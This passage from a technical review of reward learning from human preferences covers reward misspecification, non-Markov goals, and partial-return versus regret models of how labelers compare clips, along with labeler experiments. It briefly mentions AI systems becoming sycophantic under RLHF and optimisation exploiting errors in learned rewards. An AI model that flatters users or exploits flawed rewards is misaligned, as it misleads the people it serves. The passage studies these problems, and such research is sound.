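| with "wait, wait" | 1.1 | 1.1 | ring twice | 75% |
| with "ring, wait" | 1.1 | −1.1 | ring, then wait | 75% |

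The mean loss is also the same in all three rows. The last reward function happens to make a wanted behavior optimal, but it ranks "wait, ring" below everything else, even though labelers always chose that clip over unwanted ones.

Other work has found the same sensitivity in problems with a single decision. In an example from *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a group's majority preferences among three options form a cycle, and the option with the highest fitted reward depends on which pair the designer leaves out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two sets. The true preferences, averaged as log-odds, favor one set, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives that set the lower mean reward.

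Collecting labels throughout training, which helped Christiano and colleagues on Pong, would not solve the problem for the bell agent. An agent that has learned never to ring produces mostly clips without rings, and these lose to any clip with one ring. Once such comparisons outnumber the earlier ones, the fitted reward for ringing becomes positive, and the agent switches to ringing twice. Comparisons with its new clips then push that reward back down.

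### A perfect fit with the wrong attitude to risk

Contradictory labels produce a high loss, but a reward can also miss the labeler's goal while predicting every label correctly. Suppose an agent collects money for a labeler who values the square root of the total. The labeler compares finished clips without error. A larger total has a larger square root, so the labeler always picks the clip with more money. A reward equal to the money gained at each step predicts all of these choices, including those between clips that were not used in the fit.

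The trouble starts when the agent has to choose between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing:

| Gained earlier | Value of the sure 1 | Value of the gamble | Labeler prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √1 = 1 | (√3 + √0) / 2 ≈ 0.87 | the sure 1 |
| 12 | √13 ≈ 3.61 | (√15 + √12) / 2 ≈ 3.67 | the gamble |

Under the fitted reward, the gamble is worth 1.5 and the sure gain is worth 1 in both rows, so the agent always gambles. Adjusting the rewards for these outcomes cannot fix this, because the labeler's preference changes between the rows, but the comparison between the two options is the same in both unless the rewards depend on earlier gains.

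More comparisons of finished clips would not help either, because a clip shows an outcome but not its probability. Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk implies that, at typical discount factors, any other per-step reward that ranks all sequences the same way would lead the agent to take the same gambles. So the form of the model fixes the agent's attitude to risk before anyone labels a clip.

### A reward that works in one building

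A reward can also fit the labels and produce the right behavior until the environment changes. One example is the robot that should always be able to return to the start. In the building where the cellar door locks, labelers reject clips in which the robot enters the cellar, so the fitted reward penalizes entering it. This reward also predicts the labels on held-out clips from that building, and the robot trained on it does what the labelers want.

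In the building where the attic door locks, the model predicts the wrong choice whenever one clip shows the robot entering the attic and the other the cellar. Pooling labels from the two buildings doesn't solve this, because the cellar loses to the attic in one building and beats it in the other. With equal numbers of labels from each, the two rooms get equal rewards, so the rewards don't favor the safe room in either building.

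Skalse and Abate mention training in simulation as one reason to want goals of this kind. A robot that keeps its options open should cope better with differences between the simulator and the real world. But those differences also make a reward learned in the simulator unreliable, and a test set drawn from the simulator contains none of them.

### What would reveal the problem

Designers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the bell agent, that accuracy is 75% whether the reward makes the agent ring the bell never, once or twice. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the labelers are. If they contradict themselves on a quarter of the pairs, no model can do better than 75%.

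Showing labelers the same pair several times would separate these cases. Labelers in the bell task always give the same answer to the same pair, so a model that gets only 75% right must be missing something systematic. Merk and colleagues found 60.7% agreement between one person's choices and that person's hand-written reward, and repeated labels would show how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent choices.

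High accuracy does not guarantee a good policy, even when the goal is expressible. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a policy close to optimal even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a reward model at that level still produces a bad policy. The main cause is that optimization moves the agent toward behavior that was rare in the data. An inexpressible goal makes the problem worse, because the error may have a minimum that no amount of data can reduce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, lists the amplification of such errors among the field's most important open problems.

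A more informative test is to offer labelers the same choice after different histories. Suppose they prefer waiting at step 2 in 95% of comparisons after a ring at step 1, but in only 5% after a wait. Per-step rewards on this state require the two rates to be equal. This holds for any formula based only on the difference between two summed scores, including the logistic one. Random sampling rarely produces such matched pairs, so the designer has to create them by bringing the agent to the same state along different paths, which is easy in a simulator but can be difficult with a real robot.

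The designer can run a weaker version of this test on existing labels. For each choice, the designer subtracts the predicted probability from the actual outcome (1 if the labeler chose it, 0 if not) and checks whether these residuals depend on earlier events. In the bell task with equally common pairs, the residuals for ringing at step 2 average zero overall, but they are +0.5 after a wait and −0.5 after a ring.

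Residuals can also reveal the square-root labeler if the labeler sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the choice probabilities follow a logistic curve in the difference between the square roots of the two clips' totals. If neither clip has an earlier gain, the labeler picks a gain of 3 over a gain of 0 about 85% of the time. If both clips begin with a gain of 12, this falls to about 60%. A summed reward must predict the same probability in both cases, and with equal numbers of each kind of pair, the fitted probability is about 73%.

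Its accuracy is then also about 73%, the same as that of a model that included the square root, because both models always predict the larger total. Its predicted probability is correct on average too, so the designer can see the error only by separating the pairs by earlier gain.

Statisticians have long used similar checks on Bradley–Terry models. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) describes how analysts who rank scientific journals by citations check the residuals of individual journals for lack of fit. Analysts can also add the suspected factor to the model and see whether the fit improves. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) does this with simulated data on 100 items, where two extra variables affect the outcomes. The model with both variables scored clearly better on the measure of fit than models that left out one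 or both. For a reward model, the extra variable would be a fact about the past, such as whether the bell has rung, so this approach can find the dependence only if someone thinks to include the right fact.

A pattern in the residuals also does not prove that the goal is inexpressible. A labeler who values money itself but finds it harder to tell 15 from 12 than 3 from 0 could produce the same 85% and 60%. The summed reward is correct for this person, and only the assumed pattern of mistakes is wrong. To tell the two labelers apart, the designer would have to ask about risk directly, by describing the odds and asking for a choice between the sure gain and the gamble, once after an earlier gain of 0 and once after a gain of 12.

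### How much performance can be lost

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the worst-case loss from replacing several objectives with a single reward can be bounded. The bell task shows that no useful bound can cover every goal and every data set, because in that task the fit can produce a policy that never achieves a fully achievable goal. This can happen even though the policy class includes "ring, then wait". *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where training can miss the best policy in the policy class if the reward class is too weak to contain the true reward.

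Bounds do exist for narrower classes of goals. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies goals with diminishing returns, where another visit to a place never lowers the total value but adds less the more the agents have already seen. Its example is a fleet of drones monitoring traffic, where checking a road again adds little until conditions have had time to change. The paper replaces such a goal with per-step rewards that depend only on the current step and the m steps before it. For a single agent and m = 0, this is an ordinary Markov reward.

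The guarantee depends on a number cₘ, the largest fraction by which visits more than m steps ago can reduce the value of a current visit. Ignoring those visits can only overstate the value J of a policy, and the overstated value Φ satisfies

(1 − cₘ) Φ ≤ J ≤ Φ.

The truly best policy has a Φ of at least its true value J\*, and the policy that maximizes Φ has a Φ at least that high. The maximizing policy's true value is therefore at least (1 − cₘ) J\*.

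In the traffic example, cₘ = exp(−β(m + 1)), where β is the rate at which information about a road goes out of date. With β = 0.4, a value used in the experiments, a reward without memory guarantees 33% of the best possible result, and a memory of three steps raises this to 80%. These figures assume exact optimization, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of drones grows. The practical algorithm for several drones optimizes one drone at a time and has a weaker guarantee, about 44% with three steps of memory, minus a term for estimation error.

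The theorem doesn't cover "ring exactly once" because a second ring does harm. It covers "ring at least once", but the second ring adds nothing, so c₀ = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent rewarded for every ring will still ring twice and fully achieve that goal, so the guarantee can be far too pessimistic.

The theorem also applies to the square-root goal, but it guarantees only 14% of the best result, because an earlier gain of 12 reduces the value of one more unit from 1 to about 0.14. The per-step reward for this goal is the square root of each separate gain, which makes the agent always take the sure 1. If earlier gains of 0 and 12 are equally likely, that policy reaches 98.7% of the best possible average. The reward that fits the labeler's comparisons is the money itself, which makes the agent always gamble and reach 97.1%. The difference is small here, but the theorem covers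 only the square-root reward, and a designer can compute that reward only by already knowing the labeler's goal.

Some loss is unavoidable without memory. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that make several attempts at a problem and keep only the best result. After a success, the agent can take a risk on the next attempt, and after a failure, it may do better to play safe. The paper proves that policies that react to earlier results can do better by a constant factor than any policy that ignores them, even one that follows a different plan for each attempt.

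Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, come closest to a bound for learned rewards, though only for problems with a single decision and with numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Let ε be the mean squared error of the best reward function in the class, and let C measure how rare the relevant actions are in the data (in their construction, the rarer of two actions makes up 1/C of the data). They prove that for any learning method and any sufficiently large number of ratings, there is a problem in which the expected loss is at least a constant times √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. A cautious method that avoids actions with little data has an upper bound of the same form.

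The factor C appears because an error that is small on average can still be large for an action that is rare in the data. With C = 4 and ε = 0.0025, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, √(Cε) is 0.1, twice the typical error of 0.05. But the constant in the lower bound is only 1/48, so the formula describes how the loss grows but doesn't predict its size.

Lee and colleagues also identify a harmless form of misspecification. If the reward class misses only a term that depends on the situation and not on the action, fitting the differences between actions in the same situation removes the error. For the same reason, an earlier event does no harm if it adds the same amount to every continuation. The first ring in the bell task does do harm, because it changes which continuation is better.

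## Partial return and regret as models of what people compare

Labels in the bell task contradict every per-step reward because of what the labelers want. Labels can also contradict a reward that expresses the labeler's goal exactly, if the labeler compares segments by something other than the reward they contain. Knox and colleagues argue that people usually do this, and propose that regret better describes what people compare. The models in this section differ only in how they use a hidden Markov reward r to score each segment. They all apply the logistic curve to the difference between two segments' scores.

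### Two clips worth −2 each

Under the partial-return model, the score of a segment with n steps is the sum of its rewards, Σr = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁. Knox and colleagues illustrate a problem with this model using a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose the agent starts five cells from the goal. In one segment it walks two cells toward the goal, and in the other two cells away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each half the time.

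The regret model uses the optimal value V\*(s), which is the expected return from state s if the agent behaves optimally from then on. Assume for now that every action has a certain outcome. Before step t, the agent could still have achieved V\*(sₜ). It actually receives rₜ and arrives in a state worth V\*(sₜ₊₁), so the regret of the step is

V\*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁)].

When these terms are added up over the segment, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

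regret = V\*(s₀) − [Σr + V\*(sₙ)].

The start cell is worth −5. Two steps toward the goal lead to a cell worth −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away lead to a cell worth −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The model scores the segment with less regret higher, and with a gap of 4 it predicts that people will choose the first segment about 98% of the time.

In a second example, two clips show a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash, −5 for a scrape and 0 for safe driving. The first clip has the higher partial return, 0 against −5, because the crash comes after the clip ends. But its regret is 100, because the car went from a state worth 0 to a state worth −100. The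 second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

When transitions are deterministic, the two models predict the same preferences between complete episodes that start in the same state, because the start values cancel and the end values are zero, leaving only the partial returns. Their predictions differ for clips that start in different states or stop before the task is over, which includes most of the clips that labelers see.

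A clip that reaches the goal can have higher regret than one that stops short of it. In the six-cell grid with the brick, A→B→C reaches the goal but has a regret of 1, while A→D→E stops halfway with a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that people choose A→D→E 73% of the time, and the partial-return model predicts 95%, so neither fits a labeler who always picks the clip that reaches the goal.

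### Good decisions and good luck

When outcomes are uncertain, the formula above counts bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues use the example of a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal probability, which the agent can decline for a sure 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so accepting it is optimal. But an agent that accepts and loses has a regret of 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5, while an agent that declines has a regret of only 0.5.

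To correct this, let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The luck in a step is the difference between what happened and what the agent could expect from its action, [rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁)] − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ). Adding the luck back to the regret of the step removes everything that depends on the outcome:

V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) = −A\*(sₜ, aₜ).

A\* is the optimal advantage, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The general definition is therefore

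regret = −Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ),

summed over the steps of the segment. With certain outcomes there is no luck to remove, and this equals the earlier formula.

The uncorrected version can still be a sensible description of someone who judges results. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat it as a separate model, with the change in expected return as the score. For the gamble, the three scores are:

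| Model | Score of a segment | Accept and win | Accept and lose | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σr | 11 | −10 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | Σr + V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀) | 10.5 | −10.5 | −0.5 |
| Negated regret | ΣA\*(sₜ, aₜ) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between winning and losing the gamble, and prefers losing it to refusing it, even if refusing looks sensible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a less stark example, in which a delivery vehicle enters a tunnel and comes out of another at random. A sheep stands at one of the exits, and hitting it gives a reward of −50 and ends the episode. The clip with the best ending has the greater change in expected return, but a different clip has lower regret because it contains only optimal decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or the labeling interface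 influences which they use.

### Labelers with false beliefs

The regret model still assumes that mistakes follow a logistic curve, but also that people prefer good decisions to lucky results and can tell optimal from suboptimal behavior when they see it. Knox and colleagues expect this last assumption to be less true when the labeler has less expertise.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider this last assumption untenable in many applications, since one reason for building AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left edge, and the other shows two steps to the right. A labeler who thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, picks the step to the left. If the grid does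 not wrap around and the designer fits a regret model using the true layout, the model can fit this mistaken choice only by assigning a large reward to something on the left, which gives the robot a false goal.

Their alternative score is the bootstrapped return,

Σr + V(sₙ),

where V is what the labeler expects to follow, correct or not. The procedure fits r and V together and then trains the agent on r alone. The false belief about the grid goes into V, where it does no harm. The data can separate the two functions because r counts at every step and V only once, at the end. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice depends only on r.

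A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which this works. It assumes that a Markov reward expresses the labeler's preferences over endless futures, and that the labeler prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from the first. The imagined future may be wrong, but its long-run averages must not depend on where it starts. Under these assumptions, some pair (r, V) reproduces all of the labeler's comparisons between clips of any length, and the r in any such pair expresses their preferences over endless futures.

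Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated labelers. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The fit recovered the same reward from either labeler's choices. When no pair of clips ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger values of V slowed learning, and using only pairs with a common end state sped it up. Because both simulated labelers chose by bootstrapped return, the experiment shows only that the fit can separate goals from beliefs if people choose the same way.

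Unlike the change in expected return, the bootstrapped return allows V to be wrong and leaves out the value of the start state. Leaving out that value has no effect when both clips start in the same state. *SP3O* (2026) also looks for a model between partial return and regret. It uses a version of the Q function so that a clip's last state and action can matter, and suggests that labelers may need to know much less to judge clips this way than to judge regret.

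### What unlimited labels reveal

A designer may also care which way of choosing between segments would be most informative, regardless of how people actually choose. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if, given unlimited labels on all pairs of segments of a given length, every best-fitting combination of reward function and discount factor has the same optimal policies as the labeler's own reward function and discount factor.

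They prove that regret passes this test. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. A segment is therefore optimal exactly when people choose no other segment over it more than half the time. Since the data contain every possible segment, the optimal segments include every optimal action in every state. A reward function that reproduces the choice probabilities must make the same segments optimal, so it has the same optimal actions. The proof only requires that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, so their errors don't have to follow a logistic curve, and they may make no errors at all.

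Partial return fails the test if labelers never make mistakes. In the gamble, such a labeler ranks winning above declining and declining above losing. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the ranking stays the same, but the gamble is then worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should decline. The agent therefore cannot learn from these labels whether to gamble. Under regret, the labeler prefers accepting to declining if the prize is 11 and declining to accepting if it is 9, whichever way the gamble turns out. Change in expected return has the same weakness here as partial return, because it also compares outcomes.

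The problem can arise even when outcomes are certain. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour with a reward of −4 per step. Labelers who compare single steps without error always prefer a detour step to the direct exit, and they would still do so if each detour step had a reward of −6. The detour's total reward is −8 in the first case and −12 in the second, so the best route changes even though the labels stay the same. Comparing two-step clips would identify the best route in this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct, for any fixed clip length, a longer detour that causes the same problem.

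Logistic errors solve the problem in principle, because we can infer the size of the gap between two rewards from how often the labeler errs. But the practical benefit can be small. With a prize of 11, the labeler picks declining over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons, and with a prize of 9, about once in 8,100. A data set of ordinary size will contain no such errors in either case.

Knox and colleagues simulated similar gambles on small grids, using 3,000 comparisons for each grid. When the gamble yielded 1,000 or −50 and a safe exit yielded 50, the partial-return model did not lead to near-optimal behavior on any of the ten grids, with or without logistic errors in the labels. When the gamble yielded 100 or −1,000, the model failed on all ten grids if the labels had no errors and succeeded on all ten if they did. It also succeeded with two other pairs of values. The regret model,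 learning from regret-based labels, succeeded in every case.

The second failure is the constant shift from −1 to +1 per step. This shift cannot be detected from partial-return labels for clips of equal length, but it can be detected from regret-based labels, because it changes the regret of stepping into the goal. With +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never finishes collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so stepping into the goal for a final reward of 1 has a regret of 9. With −1 per step, the same step has a regret of 0.

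Knox and colleagues suggest a stopgap for partial return: fixing the reward after the end of an episode at 0 and showing clips that end early. A clip that reaches the goal on its first step then counts as shorter than one that keeps moving, so the shift no longer cancels out, as in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues. But the stopgap assumes that labelers place no value on the time after an episode ends, which may be false if finishing one job frees the robot for another.

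In simulations on 100 random grids, removing the clips that end early hurt the partial-return model but not the regret model. With those clips included, the models differed only modestly, at least when each learned from labels that followed its own assumptions. After 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behavior on 83 grids and the partial-return model on 73. After 3,000 comparisons, the numbers were 96 and 91.

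The third failure is that partial-return labels on single-step clips do not depend on the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 1 now, or take nothing now and receive 1.5 at the next step. Waiting is better if the discount factor is 0.9, because the later reward is worth 1.35, but worse if the factor is 0.5. The partial return of a single step is just its reward, so the labels are the same in both cases. Regret compares each step with the best plan, so its labels show whether waiting is optimal. Skalse and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the discount factor as known. In practice the designer has to supply it, and partial-return labels on single steps cannot show that it is wrong.

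These results are why later papers, such as *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), describe regret as having better identifiability properties than partial return. That is right if the aim is to find optimal policies in the environment where the labels come from. If the aim is to recover the reward function, partial return can be more informative, since comparisons based on it reveal the reward of every possible transition under the conditions of the theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Regret depends on the reward only through Q\*, and their results imply that comparisons based on regret can never distinguish two reward functions whose expected rewards match for every action.

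For example, when the chance of winning is 50%, a gamble that pays 11 or −10 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 are both worth 0.5 on average, so they produce identical regrets. If the agent moves to an environment where the chance of winning is 40%, the first gamble is worth −1.6 and the second 0.4. The agent should decline the first and accept the second, but it cannot determine which one it faces from regret-based labels collected in the old environment.

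Regret is also harder to fit. Partial return can be computed from the candidate rewards alone, but regret depends on the optimal values under those rewards, which change whenever the reward estimate does. Knox and colleagues approximate these values using a collection of policies computed in advance, and they acknowledge that choosing these policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

### Regret does not make more goals expressible

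Changing the preference model does not help with a goal that no Markov reward expresses. A short proof starts from a formula that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use for both partial return and regret in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The formula scores a segment by summing some function g over its steps.

Suppose a labeler has a Markov reward r and judges segments by undiscounted regret. For a given environment and a given r, the optimal advantage A\*(s, a) is a fixed number for each state and action. Define a new reward function g(s, a) = A\*(s, a). It depends on nothing but the current state and action, so it is a Markov reward. The partial return of any segment under g is

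Σg(sₜ, aₜ) = ΣA\*(sₜ, aₜ),

which is the negated regret of that segment under r. The two models therefore give the same choice probability for every pair of segments. Any ordering of segments that comes from regret under one Markov reward also comes from partial return under another. If regret is discounted within the segment, the same argument works with discounted partial returns.

Regret produces fewer orderings of segments than partial return does, because every state has at least one action with an advantage of zero, whereas a Markov reward need not be zero for any action. On a railway with no switches, for example, the train never has a choice, so every segment has zero regret and the regret model predicts that either segment in a pair is equally likely to be preferred. Partial return can still rank a stretch with a view of the sea above a tunnel.

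Marklund and Van Roy show that this restriction can cause harm when the labels actually follow partial return. In their example, staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward, while leaving it gives zero reward but leads to a bad state. Labelers who compare single steps by their rewards slightly prefer leaving. Under a regret model, this preference can only mean that leaving is the better decision, so the agent moves to the bad state.

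Regret can't express "ring the bell exactly once" either, because the argument against per-step rewards applies equally if the numbers for the four actions are advantages. The proof also requires the labeler's reward to be Markov on the state that the reward model uses. If the labeler's reward depends on whether the bell has already rung, the optimal values and advantages do too.

Change in expected return is also a sum of per-step terms, since each step contributes rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ). The bootstrapped return is not, because it adds the value of the final state without subtracting the value of the first. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between rooms P and Q, and the labeler expects a higher return from P. The clips P→Q→P and Q→P→Q contain the same two moves, so every Markov reward gives them the same total, but the bootstrapped return is higher for the clip that ends in P. No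 per-step reward can reproduce these labels, even though the labeler's goal is Markov.

Showing only pairs with a common start removes that contradiction but leaves a different ambiguity. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study such pairs with one step each and a reward model that depends only on the state. They prove that fitting partial returns to bootstrapped choices recovers the value V instead of the reward r. If the reward may depend on both the old state s and the new state s′, r(s) + V(s′) − V(s) fits the labels just as well as V(s′), because the two differ by an amount that depends only on s and cancels when both steps start from the same state. But an agent trained on V as its reward may linger in a state that is valuable only as a means to something else.

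When labels are based on regret, the fitted function has a different meaning. On the grid where each step has a reward of −1, the fitted values are 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away, up to a constant. These are advantages, but a designer who assumes partial return will interpret them as rewards. An agent trained on the exact advantages still has the same optimal policies, but this may not hold when the estimates contain errors.

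The same labels can make a correct reward look wrong. Suppose the designer uses a reward of −1 per step, which expresses the goal exactly, and checks it against people's choices between clips of equal length that stop before the goal. Every such pair has equal partial returns, so the reward predicts the choices no better than chance. But the labelers choose the clip with more progress 98% of the time when the regrets are 0 and 4. A different per-step function would fit these labels perfectly, but the designer might conclude that the goal depends on history and needs a reward model with memory.

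Offering labelers the same choice after different histories helps distinguish these cases. If two clips share their first steps, those steps add the same regret to both, so a labeler who judges by regret has the same preference about the next step whatever came before. A labeler who wants exactly one ring reverses their preference after the first ring. A direct check in the quadrotor study by Merk and colleagues would be to estimate the optimal advantages under the labeler's hand-written reward and test whether they predict the choices better than the reward itself does.

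## What human labelers do when they compare trajectories

An experimenter must know what reward people have in mind to find out whether they judge clips by partial return, regret or something else. Knox and colleagues therefore taught people a reward function before asking them to compare clips. They could then test which preference model better predicted the choices. They gave the learning algorithm only those choices, and could also test whether the rewards it learned with each model led to good behavior.

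### The delivery task

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, learned to steer a delivery van across a grid. The instructions expressed rewards in dollars. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either event ended the episode. After practicing on small maps and on the 10-by-10 map used in the study, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Bad behavior was easy to spot on this map, but the best route was hard to work out. This put the regret model at some disadvantage, because it assumes people recognize optimal decisions.

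Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of their 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension quiz, and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 made 1,812 choices across 1,245 different pairs of clips, so the results describe attentive labelers who understood the reward, about a third of the participants. Many of the pairs were included because partial return and regret predict opposite choices for them, so the pairs are not a random sample of the van's behavior.

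### Where a clip ends matters

Knox and colleagues gave each model the true reward, fitted only its scale, and measured the cross-entropy loss on choices held out from the fit:

| Preference model | Mean loss per choice |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, each with its own weight | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but no model predicted them well. A loss of 0.573 means the regret model gave the actual choice a probability of about 56% (as a geometric mean), against 54% for partial return. One reason is that people could answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. Allowing for a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

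A separate test held the difference in partial return constant. Among pairs in which the first clip earned exactly $1 less than the second, and among those in which it earned exactly $2 less, people's choices still correlated with how much the state values changed from start to end (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). People who looked only at the reward within each clip would show no such correlation.

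In the last model in the table, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the value of the end state and −0.53 on the value of the start state, relative to a weight of 1 on partial return. These two weights would be 1 and −1 under regret, and 0 and 0 under partial return. Under Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which leaves out the start state, they would be 1 and 0 if labelers estimated values correctly. The data therefore show clearly that people care where a clip ends, but the weight on the start state is about halfway between the weights for regret and bootstrapped return.

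For example, suppose two clips show only perfect moves, but one van starts five moves closer to the destination. Both clips have zero regret, so the regret model predicts indifference. The fitted weights imply that people choose the closer van about two times in three. They seem to give it some credit for its position as well as its decisions. The weights are averages over 50 people, though, so some may have judged by regret while others ignored the start.

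People's choices were also noisier than the rewards they were taught would predict. If two clips had the same start and end values but one earned $4 more, the fitted weights imply that people would pick the higher-earning clip about 80% of the time. The logistic formula with the original dollar amounts predicts 98%.

### Policies learned from the choices

Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 choices into equal parts and learned a reward from each part with each model. They scored the best policy under each learned reward on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1. With about 180 choices or more, both models always scored above 0.9, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model passed 0.9 more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant except with the smallest sets (p = 0.076). On this map,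 the regret model's main practical advantage was needing fewer labels.

About a fifth of the data in that comparison comes from a second round, which Knox and colleagues collected specifically to help the partial-return model. With the first round alone, its policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. In the first round, the two clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the end of the episode, so a constant added to the reward for every move could not be detected from the labels. A score that low probably comes from a van that drives around forever and is penalized for every move.

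The second round added pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other. Removing only those pairs brought the score back to −12.7, so this failure is better evidence of which rewards the pairs could distinguish than of how people choose. The loss comparison is better evidence of how people choose, because both of its models start from the true reward.

Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same prices and penalties. The regret and partial-return models did about equally well at several data sizes, and the regret model did better at the others. With about 90 or 360 choices, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal performance roughly twice as often.

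### Changing how people choose

If people don't choose the way a model assumes, a designer can replace the model or try to influence how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people in five experiments, each with a control group and two groups that they steered toward different preference models. The table shows how often people picked the clip that the target model scores higher:

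| Intervention | People (steered / control) | Target model | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the statistic | 39 / 42 | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | 43 / 42 | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people to use it | 10 / 10 | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | 10 / 10 | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, then switch to a new domain | 10 / 10 | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | 10 / 10 | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
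| Reword the question | 9 / 9 | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | 9 / 9 | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reword it, with random outcomes | 10 / 10 | change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | 10 / 10 | regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret but were not told to use it. Both displays shifted choices toward the target model (p < 0.01) and generally improved the rewards learned with that model. The designer must know the true reward to use this method, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. The experiment's control group probably overlaps with the data of Knox and colleagues, since both have 50 people, two rounds and almost the same number of choices.

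The training experiment is closer to something a designer could use. People learned to calculate either the "score so far", which is the partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips with a common start the same way regret does. They practiced on twelve pairs with feedback. The question during the real comparisons named the quantity they had learned, so the experiment measures how well people follow an explicit rule, not whether training changes their spontaneous judgment. Each group's preferences moved toward its target model (p < 0.01). Better knowledge of the rewards can't fully explain this, because the preferences of people trained on partial return fit the regret model worse than the control group's did.

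Training labelers on regret improved the learned rewards, but training them on partial return made the rewards worse. Most of the clips came from random moves, and too few reached the destination early to determine the constant that partial return leaves open. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial labels for such clips, the partial-return model did better with every group's data. So labelers can follow the assumed model closely and still give labels that don't determine a good reward.

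### Training that did not carry over

In practice, a designer would have to train labelers on a task with known rewards and then have them compare trajectories on a task without known rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues imitated this by training people on the delivery task and then collecting their choices in a spaceship task with different costs and hazards. The experimenters still taught people the spaceship task's rewards in order to evaluate the results. Training on partial return carried over to the spaceship task (p < 0.01), but training on regret had no detectable effect on people's choices there.

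Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect mental fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate than partial return. On a seven-point scale, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for partial return. Both ratings are near the easy end, so fatigue seems an incomplete explanation. People also rated their ability to determine regret at 4.6, compared with 6.0 for partial return, which suggests that the calculation was the obstacle. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose teaching regret through intuition rather than calculation, since people already lean toward regret without instruction.

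The rewards learned from the regret-trained group still led to near-optimal behavior more often than those from the control group. The reason is unclear, since the choices fitted the regret model no better, and with ten people per group the difference may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

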